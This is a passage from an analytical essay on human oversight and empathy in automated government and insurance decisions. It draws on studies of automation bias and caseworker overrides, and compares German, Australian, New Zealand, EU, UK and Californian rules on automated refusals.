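American sentencing shows that guidelines can reduce noise. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared federal judges before and after national guidelines took effect in 1987. The expected difference in average sentence between two typical judges fell from about 17 to 11 per cent. The true improvement may be smaller, because the guidelines gave prosecutors more influence over sentences through their choice of charges, and prosecutors also differ.

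The same guidelines also show how consistency can spread a bias. They used a ratio from a 1986 law that treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Most defendants in crack cases were Black, so judges who followed the guidelines gave Black defendants much longer sentences for a similar drug. Congress first reduced the ratio in 2010, to 18 to 1.

### One repeated error or many scattered ones

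Software that gives the same answer to the same facts does not have this kind of noise. Some current models are not that consistent, including the small ones that ranked homeless households in a different order on each run. A fixed formula is, and the Australian government defends its aged-care tool partly on grounds of consistency. Sympathy for a defendant also swayed federal judges in one experiment, and a claimant assessed by a fixed formula does not have to worry about being less likeable than the next person.

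When a consistent program is wrong about a type of case, however, it is wrong about everyone with that type of case. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 30 per cent of valid claims, more or less at random, while a program wrongly refuses only 20 per cent, all from people with irregular earnings. The program makes fewer mistakes on the first decision. If every refused claimant then asks for a fresh decision, a second official will wrongly refuse 30 per cent of the remaining 30 per cent, which leaves 9 per cent of valid claims unpaid. Running the program again leaves the same 20 per cent unpaid. The officials' advantage shrinks if few people ask for a second decision, or if the officials share a prejudice, because the second official will then tend to repeat the first one's mistakes.

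An agency can correct a program's error for everyone at once, including people who never complain. It may also find the error more easily, because a few dozen cases of the same type will all be wrong in the same way, while an official's unfair refusals may each look like a reasonable judgement. But somebody has to check the cases and be willing to act on what they find. Under Robodebt, the Australian government kept relying on averages for years after officials had evidence that they were unreliable.

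## Whether a human with the last word uses empathy

An agency worried about a program repeating its errors can have the program recommend a result and leave the final decision to a caseworker. Governments typically use algorithms this way in serious decisions, as Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. The argument from empathy assumes that the caseworker will notice and weigh what the program missed. To do that, the caseworker needs information about the claimant, time to consider it, and the authority and willingness to reject the recommendation.

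### What a caseworker needs before he can disagree

Suppose a program recommends refusing the late claim for carer's allowance, and the caseworker's screen shows two dates, the recommendation and a "confirm" button, but not the claimant's line about her mother and the unfinished form. An empathetic official will then confirm the refusal as readily as an indifferent one. A screen can also hide how doubtful a recommendation is. According to Rambjer (2025) in *Prediction versus Discretion*, the Swedish employment service's algorithm gives each jobseeker a score, but caseworkers see only the resulting category. So they cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one.

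A full file doesn't help a caseworker much if they have only two minutes to read it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) warns that officials may "rubber stamp" a prepared decision because they lack the time, context or skills to decide the case properly.

Human authority over these decisions can be partial. Assessors in Australian aged care have no authority over the level of someone's ongoing funding. In 2022, Swedish caseworkers could overrule many of an algorithm's recommendations, but they needed a committee's approval to send a jobseeker to private job-search coaching that the algorithm had not recommended.

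A caseworker who has everything he needs to overrule the software may still prefer to follow it. If he confirms a refusal that turns out to be wrong, he did what the software advised, but if he goes against the advice and pays a false claim, he has to explain why he thought he knew better. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* points out that some people follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A caseworker can do this even while feeling very sorry for the claimant.

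### Refusals in 1.2 seconds

A person can sign off on a decision without reviewing the case. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether a patient's diagnosis and treatment matched a list. If they matched, the system approved payment. If not, a Cigna doctor could refuse to pay on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

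Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused about 60,000 in a single month. According to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

Cigna called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. The company told journalists that it uses the technology to check the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster, according to The Hospitalist. In an OPB interview, the presenter summarised Cigna as also saying that automation gives medical directors time for complex reviews and that a refusal should not cost patients extra if they use providers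 in its network.

These replies mainly concern how much harm the refusals did. A quick refusal may be harmless if the only problem is a wrong code and the patient never gets a bill. But nobody can judge in a second whether a particular patient needed a test. The speed also does not show how many refusals were wrong. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna, cited a set of refusals of which about 80 per cent were later reversed. She asked whether the figures were typical of Cigna's commercial plans, so the 80 per cent is not an error rate for PxDx.

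Cigna's PxDx system matches codes and is much simpler than a language model, and Cigna may have changed its procedures since 2022. The doctors had medical training and presumably sympathy for sick people, but neither could affect the result for a patient whose file they had not opened.

### How readily people accept a wrong recommendation

Automation bias can affect even people who open the file. Green distinguishes errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no warning, from errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A caseworker makes an error of omission if he overlooks an urgent claim that the program did not flag, and an error of commission if he reads the hospital's letter and still confirms the refusal.

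Small inconveniences can make the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Participants who thought well of AI also corrected fewer mistakes.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. Labelling data for a researcher under those conditions is a poor model of deciding whether a family can pay its rent. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that resembled their real work. This is encouraging for human oversight,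 although experts with a Cigna doctor's workload may also have a strong incentive to finish quickly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI recommendation was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Beliefs about AI and experience with it made no detectable difference. The comparison cannot show whether the cadets did better because of their training or because the academy selects unusual people. The task also had a right answer that could be checked against a picture, which a caseworker deciding whether a reason amounts to "good cause" does not have.

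Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms in general or only when the advice suits their prejudices. They gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In a second study, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction was attributed to an algorithm or an expert.

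If caseworkers behave like this, they will use the override mostly for people they already find credible, and a human check will give the least protection to claimants whom officials tend to misjudge. But a third study, with Dutch civil servants, found neither general nor selective deference to the algorithm. It took place soon after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. The evidence for selective deference therefore comes from participants who were not recruited as officials, and it is not known how long a scandal keeps officials alert.

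### What happened when Swedish caseworkers disagreed

An override helps a claimant only if the caseworker's answer is better than the program's. Rambjer examined this in a working paper on 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service in 2022. After a remote meeting with a jobseeker, the caseworker decided whether the person should look for work alone or join a programme such as coaching or training. Jobseekers chose the meeting time but not the caseworker, so each caseworker saw a broadly similar mix of people.

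The algorithm classified only 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification. It relied heavily on postcodes because it had few facts about individuals. Even so, the caseworkers did worse when they departed from it.

The service wanted to give priority to the people least likely to find work by themselves. If it chooses well, the people left to search alone should find jobs at a high rate. Caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered that rate by 1.3 percentage points, and only 20 per cent of caseworkers achieved a higher rate than the algorithm would have. Jobseekers whose caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often also had lower employment overall.

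This is strong evidence against assuming that a conversation and discretion are enough to improve on a weak program. It is weaker evidence that the caseworkers lacked understanding, because they had instructions to take jobseekers' wishes into account. A man may want to search for work alone because he found his last training course humiliating. A caseworker who agrees has used empathy, but her decision counts against her in these figures if he would have found work sooner on a course.

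The reasons caseworkers recorded give some support to this reading. When they kept someone out of a programme because they thought the person would soon find work, their predictions were better than chance. Rambjer infers that poor prediction alone is unlikely to explain the results, and that caseworkers often had other aims.

One such aim may have been fairness between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers offset this by sending more Swedish-born jobseekers to programmes. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born and did not change among immigrants.

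### Whether the advice changes what officials feel

Software may also affect how an official feels about a claimant. Eva-Madeleine Schmidt, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, studies this in controlled experiments. *Reconfiguring Empathy* (2026), an extended abstract of her doctoral work for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, reports preliminary data from a study of administrative decisions. Participants who received AI recommendations approved fewer applications than a control group. They also felt more certain, less responsible and more distant from the situation.

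If larger studies confirm this, agencies cannot assume that caseworkers will feel as much empathy after reading a recommendation as before. The effect would not always be bad. A lower approval rate is an improvement if the extra refusals are correct, and some emotional distance might have stopped Batson's participants from moving Sheri up the waiting list. It is harder to defend caseworkers feeling less responsible, since the agency keeps a person in the process partly to take responsibility.

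Schmidt's other experiments suggest that the direction of such effects is hard to predict. Participants watched appeals for donations, and in some of them an AI filter altered the speaker's facial expression. Filters that made the face neutral slightly increased both empathy and donations, while sad and angry filters had almost no effect. An initial study, which Schmidt describes in *Filtering out Empathy*, had found no significant effect of the neutral filter.

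### Green on oversight that excuses bad tools

Green argues that requiring a human overseer can make matters worse. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and compared the role they give people with research on how people behave in it. He concludes that the vast majority of the evidence shows that people are unreliable overseers. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but many do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's advice can even make people trust it more when it is wrong.

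The second part of his argument is about the politics of adopting an algorithm. Legislators and the public worry that it makes mistakes or ignores individual circumstances. The agency answers that a person will make the final decision, which eases the worry without improving the algorithm. If the person cannot catch the mistakes, the promise of oversight has helped the agency adopt a faulty algorithm.

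Green thinks some regulators miss the point when they advise counting an algorithm's decisions as fully automated if officials agree with it too often. If a tool is so poor that officials must keep overruling it, the agency should repair it or stop using it. If a program refuses every carer whose parent was still alive at the deadline, correcting the program will help more people than hoping that each caseworker notices the mistake.

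This reasoning works best for errors that recur, and less well for a reason that appears once and that no designer foresaw, which is the kind of case equity exists for. Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, and officials may be better at judging whether a reason is good than at forecasting an arrest. Even among predictions there are exceptions. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

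Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval of its report. This puts the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, but an agency could still produce a thorough report and then cut the time caseworkers have for each file.

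### Who takes the blame

When an overseer misses a mistake, managers can say that he made the final decision. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human in an automated system may likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, adds that blaming the individual may be unfair and distract from structural remedies. Green also argues that oversight policies shift accountability from agency leaders to frontline staff, who have little power over the system.

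This weakens the idea that an agency can answer Weizenbaum's complaint about responsibility by making a named official accountable. An official who had two minutes and could not see why the claimant claimed late is the wrong person to blame. It would be fairer to hold him responsible for what he could have found out in that time, and to hold his managers responsible for the time limit and for what the screen showed.

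### Designing oversight and testing it

Many of these failures have practical remedies. The Straits Times column describes two lessons from airlines' decades of experience with automation: pilots need training in how each automated mode can fail, and they should sometimes fly by hand to keep their skills. A benefits agency could likewise give caseworkers some files without a recommendation. Schmitz and Bryson argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that a bureaucracy can always adopt AI in a way that increases its legitimacy, but only with careful design of both the system and the institution. In her review of earlier research, Rambjer mentions a 2025 study in which working with an algorithm improved outcomes in social services.

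Unlike a pilot, who usually finds out quickly that something has gone wrong, a caseworker who refuses a valid claim may never hear of it if the claimant gives up, so the agency has to create that feedback. It could mix some old files with recommendations it knows to be wrong into the caseworkers' normal work and count how many of those recommendations they reject, much as the West Point experiment did. It would also have to include correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would catch every error.

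In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed frontline officials about whether they ignore such tools, defer to them or combine them with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Interviews can show what officials believe they do, but a test with planted errors shows whether they notice a bad recommendation.

### Signs that a person made the decision

An agency's ordinary records can give some indication of whether caseworkers use empathy, starting with the time they spend on each file. A very short time is nearly conclusive evidence that they don't, since nobody can read a file in 1.2 seconds. A long time proves less, because the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else. The agency should look at refusals separately, since quick approvals would otherwise obscure how long refusals take.

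The override rate is harder to interpret. The table shows three invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations of which 100 are wrong.

| Office | Overrides | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |
| Overrides with care | 50 | 40 | 10 | 70 |

The last two offices have the same override rate, but one makes twice as many wrong decisions as the other. An override rate of zero over thousands of cases suggests that no human is really deciding them, unless the program is extremely good. A higher rate is reassuring only if someone checks a sample of the overrides against the full facts. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, since the office that overrides at random would meet it.

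Recorded reasons are better evidence that an official considered the claim if they contain something that the recommendation did not. "Agree with system" would fit any file, but "Hospital confirms admission on the evening she left the form" could be written only after looking at this one. A language model could have done that instead of the official, so the agency should compare the reasons with the time spent. Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation of job-search coaching, and 3,161 such records gave Rambjer useful evidence about their aims. But if officials must give reasons only when they disagree, agreeing is less work, and the labelling experiment suggests that people will then correct fewer errors. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that incentive.

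Contact with the claimant is the sign most closely related to empathy. The agency can record whether the person who made the final decision spoke to the claimant first, and whether the conversation changed the recommended result. Contact does not guarantee a better decision, since the Swedish caseworkers met their jobseekers and still did worse than the algorithm on employment. But if hundreds of people explain why they claimed late and no recommendation changes, the caseworkers are probably just announcing the program's decisions.

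## Where laws draw the line

Legal systems differ on whether an official who announces a refusal generated by software, without considering the claim, has made the decision. Legislators have limited automation with different tests, none of which mentions empathy. The tests include what kind of judgement the decision requires, how much it affects the person, whether the claim is granted or refused, and who supervises the software. The woman who claimed carer's allowance five weeks late because her mother was dying would be treated differently under each.

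### German law and the exclusion of discretion

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision by fully automatic means only if legislation permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (Lexmea, *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Most German states have since copied the federal section (Guckelberger, 2024, *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*).

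A ban on automating discretionary decisions can block automation where nobody needs empathy. A Bundestag paper describes a plan to let Germany's aviation office register drone operators automatically. The office still couldn't automate the fee notices, because the regulations set a range of fees and choosing an amount within it requires discretion. A fixed fee would remove the obstacle. Households owe a flat broadcasting fee, for example, and broadcasters may automate their notices under a similar rule, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*.

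The section also protects less human judgement than it seems to. German lawyers use the term "margin of assessment" only for the few judgements that courts do not fully re-examine, such as exam marks. "Good cause" would normally leave no such margin, because a court could decide for itself whether the woman's reason was good enough. The official has no discretion either, because an official who finds good cause must pay. A program could therefore rule on the woman's reason without breaching section 35a, if legislation permitted it.

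German benefits fall under a different provision, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Guckelberger explains that legislators saw tax and social security as especially suitable for automation, and that the authorities decide whether to automate. But section 31a requires the authorities to consider relevant facts that a claimant states and the automatic procedure would miss.

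The second requirement would help the woman more than section 35a would, because it covers what she wrote about her mother. An agency whose program reads only dates would therefore have to pass her file to an official. In this way the provision partly substitutes for cognitive empathy. It would help much less if a claimant was too upset or ashamed to write anything in the box.

### How Australia lets computers exercise discretion

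Australia's parliament took nearly the opposite approach in 2026, in a law on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). It allows computer programs to make "evaluative determinations". According to the Australian Parliament's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the term covers exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind.

The definition includes some decisions that need very little judgement. For example, the agency that runs the scheme may pay a claim only if its chief executive is "satisfied" that the claim arrived on time and in the right form. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so this counts as an evaluative determination, although checking the claim's date and form could be enough to decide it.

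The government introduced the bill on 14 May 2026 (Australian Parliament, *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26*, 2026). Parliament passed it on 19 August (NDIS Commission, *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026*, 2026), and it received royal assent the next day (abilityNEWS, 2026). The automation provisions took effect seven days later. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no last-minute Senate amendments to them.

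A program can make an evaluative determination only by following a published "standard operating procedure instrument", in which the chief executive lists circumstances where the answer is always yes and others where it is always no. Each circumstance must be objective enough for a program to detect, and a person decides every case that fits none of them. For instance, a program might approve equipment that is cheap, on an approved list and consistent with the person's plan.

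The NDIS law does not cover carer's allowance, but suppose a similar law did. The chief executive could specify that claimants always have good cause if a parent died within three months of the deadline. The program would then pay the woman at once. The chief executive could also specify that claimants never have good cause if they opened the form before the deadline and left it unfinished. That fact is just as objective, and the program would refuse her without anyone reading her line about her mother.

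The chief executive would have to be satisfied that such an instruction was consistent with how he could decide the case himself, and a court might well reject such a crude rule. But the example shows that objectivity is a weak safeguard for refusals. The objectivity requirement may also weaken as technology improves, because it depends on what a program can ascertain. The memorandum's examples involve prices, dates and lists, but a language model can also detect that a letter mentions a dying parent.

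### The case for the NDIS law and against it

The government's best argument for automation is volume, since the agency processes more than 660,000 claims for payment a day and could not do so by hand. The law lists only four sections that the agency may automate, three of them about payments. The government says it left out provisions where it did not yet know whether automation would be appropriate.

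The law also has safeguards. The agency must publish a proposed instrument seven days before the chief executive makes it, and any notice that the law already requires must tell the person that a program took the action. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that programs act lawfully, and can replace a wrong result and backdate the correction. Existing rights of review remain. But a decision stays valid even if the chief executive fails to take those steps or the notice omits the program's role. According to the Australian Parliament's memorandum, doubts about thousands of daily decisions could otherwise disrupt people's support.

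Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) made the main case against the bill before it passed, in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. They work at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, and Santow is a former Human Rights Commissioner. They know of no earlier Australian law that expressly authorised automating discretionary decisions. They object that the minister can add almost any other provision of the scheme's legislation to the list. Parliament can overturn an addition, but for evaluative determinations the minister only has to be satisfied that it is "appropriate". The agency is already considering automated checks of age and residence.

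Brennan and colleagues also object that only the chief executive can replace a program's result, and that nobody can compel him to consider a request. If a program decided all 660,000 daily claims and got one in 10,000 wrong, he would have 66 results a day to replace. Claimants can still use the ordinary review process where one exists, but they would have to wait, and many would not know how to apply.

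Brennan and colleagues pointed out that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version partly answers their criticism by adding an approval, the equipment example, but the law still allows automatic refusals. They would generally ban the automation of discretion unless it clearly benefits the person affected.

For payments, they may overestimate what claimants lose. An official who checks whether an invoice is more than 90 days old has little use for empathy, although she might need it to understand why the invoice is late. Automation would matter much more if it decided how much support people get. The law's list includes the whole section on the contents of existing support plans, although the memorandum says the purpose is to let programs sort supports into groups.

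New-style plans are not on the list. In December 2025 the agency said that trained staff would always approve them, according to Dubbo Photo News. But Brennan and colleagues cite reports that staff could not change the funding a tool produced and could only request another assessment with different inputs. If staff cannot amend a plan, their approval offers little more protection than the signature of an Australian aged-care delegate.

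Human control also doesn't guarantee understanding. Katherine McAlister, whose son has a terminal brain disease, told Dubbo Photo News that a planner had cut his funding by 75 per cent without reading his reports. She is now campaigning for human oversight of the new plans. Her experience supports requiring decision-makers to read the evidence at least as much as it supports requiring a person to decide. The rules remain unsettled, and on 1 October 2026 PWDA's *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026) noted that much of the detail was still being developed.

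### "Straightforward" decisions in New Zealand

New Zealand's Parliament passed the Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill at its third reading, the final vote, on 29 May 2026. According to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the ministry will automate decisions that are straightforward and "do not require discretion". The minister, Louise Upston, said this would give case managers more time with clients. The bill also contains requirements on bias, transparency and human oversight.

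The Green Party (2026) described the bill differently, as allowing automation of "any and all" benefit decisions. It argued that a computer cannot see the humanity of someone in poverty or weigh what a refusal would do to their life. Both descriptions may be accurate if the government is describing how it plans to use the power and the Greens are describing how far the power extends. In that case, a later minister could automate more than straightforward decisions without asking Parliament to change the law.

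A program that counts days would treat the late claim as straightforward, and "good cause" involves no discretion. A rule about straightforward cases can protect the woman only if someone first recognises that her reason needs judgement. The government also told editors that automated decision-making "is not generative AI". This suggests that it does not intend to have a language model read her reason, but a note to editors does not bind the ministry.

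### Australia's planned general framework

By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions. Brennan and colleagues say governments added them piecemeal, often without safeguards. The Robodebt royal commission had called for a consistent framework, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024, but by May 2026 it had published no conclusions.

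iTnews reported later in 2026 that the government had made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of it. Its stated aim is fair, accurate and transparent decisions. It remains a plan, so the woman could not rely on it.

A framework could at least help claimants find out when software has refused their claims. A claimant who does not know this cannot invoke a right that applies only to automated decisions. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

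### European rules based on the effect on the person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The right applies whether or not the decision required judgement. Refusing the woman's claim has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies whether the program only counted days or also assessed her reason.

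The article has three exceptions: the person has explicitly consented, a contract makes the decision necessary, or national or EU law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally rely on the third. For consent and contracts, the article expressly guarantees human intervention and a chance for people to state their view and contest the decision. It does not list the safeguards required when a law authorises the decision. A country could therefore let software refuse the woman without human intervention if its legislation adequately protected her interests in another way.

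In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a loan applicant, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might have no effective protection, because the lender could deny acting automatically and SCHUFA could deny making a decision.

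The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning should extend to a caseworker who routinely confirms a program's recommendation. The ruling would matter much less if he read the woman's file and reached his own view. The court did not set a rate of agreement above which a recommendation counts as a decision. A claimant would need evidence of how officials work, which usually only the agency has.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them give their views, have a person intervene and contest the result. A decision counts as automated if no person was meaningfully involved. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

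Those limits would probably not help the woman, because the hospital's letter is about her mother, who has died, and British data protection law covers only living people. If she had claimed late because of her own depression, the stricter limits would apply. An official should show her the same understanding in either case, so the distinction protects her privacy rather than her interest in empathy.

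The British rules give her a person to talk to, but only after the program has refused her and only if she asks. She might get her money that way, but someone too ill or exhausted to ask would not.

### American limits on refusing healthcare

Some American rules on health insurance treat refusals more strictly than approvals. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Insurers may still use software to assist the professional.

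Since 2024, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, has required the private insurers that offer Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's history, physicians' recommendations and clinical notes. Under federal guidance from February 2024, for example, an insurer cannot end coverage solely on an algorithm's prediction of how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. A physician or other suitable professional must also review a refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it.

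These rules protect professional knowledge and attention to the individual. A doctor could follow them without feeling anything for the patient, but could hardly do so while working as fast as Cigna's doctors. Such a rule might help the Australian mother with a fast-moving neurological disease more than a general right to human contact would, because the main problem in her case was a lack of clinical judgement.

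These rules would not help the woman who claimed late, even if they covered benefits, because they concern medical necessity, not missed deadlines. Legislators would have to extend the principle to other reasons for refusal. Software could then approve her claim immediately, but only an official who had considered her circumstances could refuse it.

It can be hard to tell a refusal from an approval. The Australian aged-care tool gives almost everyone it assesses some level of funding, so a person who needs level 4 and gets level 3 has formally been approved. California's law helps with such cases because it also covers decisions that "modify" care. A test based on outcomes also leaves mistaken approvals to the software, which matters in a scheme with a fixed budget.

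### Supervision under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems rather than individual decisions. It classifies as high-risk most AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Designers will have to enable people to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act mentions automation bias. Agencies will have to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. A person affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

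The requirement of authority is valuable, as the Australian aged-care tool shows, but the Act does not require a person to approve each decision about benefits. An agency could let a program refuse the woman while trained staff monitored its overall performance. Those staff might notice that the program refused too many carers without ever seeing her file.

The Act also applies only to AI, and its definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging. A simple program that cannot process an unexpected reason may therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a language model that can. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

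### When an official confirms a refusal without reading it

The laws differ most in how they treat an official who signs a computer program's refusal without opening the file. The table is based on the assumption that each test applies to carer's allowance and that the American rules cover every reason for refusal.

| Legal test | A program refuses the woman | An official confirms the refusal unread |
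|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Allowed if legislation permits it | Outside the section |
| Germany, social security law | An official should probably take the case, because she gave a reason | Outside the section |
| Australia, NDIS law | Allowed if a published instruction says "always no" | Outside the automation rules |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allowed only with legal authority and safeguards | Probably counts as automated |
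| UK, 2025 Act | Allowed, with human intervention on request | Counts as automated |
| California's rule, extended | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| EU AI Act | Allowed under supervision | Allowed, but may show that supervision is inadequate |

Both German provisions cover only full automation, so an agency can avoid them by having an official sign the decision. The official still has other duties, such as investigating the facts, but the woman would have to show that he neglected them. The Australian Parliament's memorandum likewise says that an agency generally needs no special authority for a program that only helps someone decide.

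Austria has traditionally required an official to approve written decisions. A 2026 draft law in the Austrian Parliament's records would allow fully automated ones. How much claimants would lose, if anything, depends on whether officials now read the file before they approve a decision.

California's test comes closest of these tests to requiring the work that makes empathy useful, because it states what the person must consider before refusing. A similar rule for late claims could require an official to read the claimant's reason and the log of the unfinished form. It could also require him to phone her and ask why she had stopped, since no rule could make him guess that the hospital had rung.

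## How to choose which decisions to delegate

Most of these laws leave a benefits agency considerable choice about what its software may decide, and scholars give conflicting advice. Some want claimants to have a right to a human decision. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, would rather give them a right to software that works properly. Under a popular compromise, software settles routine claims and people decide the rest.

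### The right to a human decision

In 1978 a French law banned certain decisions about people's conduct that relied solely on automated profiling. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human rights*, traces this protection through European data protection law, an African Union treaty and Chinese legislation, and argues that it is well on its way to becoming a universal human right. Lawmakers have justified it by arguing that automated decisions can be arbitrary, unaccountable and discriminatory, and that they exclude people from decisions about themselves. They have also appealed to dignity, saying that a program has no empathy and deals with people's "data shadows" instead of the people.

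These reasons do not all support the same right. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an automated decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of automation, and a ban on machines in particular kinds of decision. A claimant who fears that a program will misread her letter may need only a reviewer, but one who finds it degrading to be judged by software needs to be able to opt out beforehand. A ban would also require human decisions for the American food-benefit applicants who were ashamed to deal with officials. Shany observes that several legal instruments let people consent to automated decisions or opt out of them, which may mean that their drafters intended something weaker than an ordinary human right. But if the right exists to protect the claimant's dignity, it seems sensible to let her waive it.

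Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, defend human decisions against what they call the "Awful Human Argument", the claim that people decide so badly that machines must do better. They reply that a machine changes what the decision is about, rather than making the same decision with fewer mistakes, because it gives more weight to whatever can be counted. Databases record what people did but not why. Solove and Matsumi add that decisions about people's welfare need emotion and value judgements, which algorithms cannot yet supply and perhaps never will.

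Language models have weakened the part about counting, since they can read the woman's line about her dying mother as text. The part about value judgements has held up better, but it supports leaving the decision to an official only if the official makes that judgement well, and Solove and Matsumi admit that human decisions are often bad.

### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, starts with a case that seems to count against his argument. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, so she could not get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into it. Most people would conclude that the state owed her a human review from the start.

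Huq thinks the more important question is whether the background check was a bad system, because a reviewer who rescues Taylor may make new mistakes in other cases. Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* makes the same argument for general readers. It cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, which found that adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more errors. Huq also points to American sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom in 2005 to depart from the national guidelines.

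This evidence supports delegating predictions more strongly than delegating judgements about reasons. Meehl compared forecasts, which later events can prove right or wrong. A wider spread of sentences shows that judges disagreed more, but not how many were wrong. Huq gives the clearer example of Flint, Michigan, which dropped a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 under pressure from residents. The city went back to human choices, which had a far lower success rate. Digging up a pipe shows whether the tool was right, but there is no similar way to check whether a claimant had good cause.

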